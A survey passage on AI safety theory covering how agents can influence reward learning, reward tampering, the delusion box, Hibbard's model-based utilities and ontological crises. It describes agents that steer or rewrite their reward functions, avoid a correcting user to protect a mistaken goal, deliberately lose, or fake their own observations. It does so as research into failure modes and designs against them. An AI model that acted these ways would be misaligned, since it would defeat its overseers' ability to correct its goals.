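A careless rule for P(U|h) lets an agent choose its own goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it maximises its reward by asking the mother, but learns nothing from her answer.

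It isn't enough to require that the agent's actions leave the expected result of learning unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets one when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, but the agent will swap the rewards because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

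Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment:

P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) P(μ|h)

Here R is a reward function and μ is a possible environment. The child's learning has this property if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then only reveals a fact. Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward that the agent would have learned under a fixed, harmless policy. The agent might still seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating people.

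*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares several agent designs in a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or change the function directly.

| Design | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
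| Judges the future by its current function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its current function and ignores possible changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Learns the user's true reward function from trusted corrections | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The second design shows that an agent can protect a mistaken goal without tampering with anything. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) warns that an agent still learning its values might remove the part of itself that learns them in order to protect its current goal.

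### Hibbard's model-based utilities

An agent may also deceive itself. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. They argued that an agent whose utility depends only on observations will use the box. They calculated that if the box gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent can earn at most 0.8 without it, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 83 percent sure that the box exists.

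Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history, then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h,q) u_q(h,z)

where z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. False observations don't improve these states, and they make it harder for the agent to know what the states are.

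In one of Hibbard's two examples, an agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts an environment variable that takes a new random value every four steps. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the delusion box it can only guess, for an average of 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples aren't a general proof. Both examples also reward correct guesses about the environment, which gives the agent a direct reason to keep observing. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its observations.

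Hibbard's method addresses a different problem from Dewey's. Hibbard's agent has a fixed goal, but it has to find that goal in a model it hasn't learned yet. A designer might specify "John Smith is healthy", but the agent can't use this goal if nothing in its model matches "John Smith".

A better model can also make an agent's existing goal meaningless. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In Soares's example, an agent is supposed to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If its new model of physics contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, the agent may find no carbon atoms and become indifferent between nearly all outcomes.

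De Blanc's partial solution is to look for the translation between the two models that best preserves their predictions. In a test, an agent believed that a corridor had four squares and wanted to stand at its right-hand end. The agent then discovered a fifth square. The translation matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.
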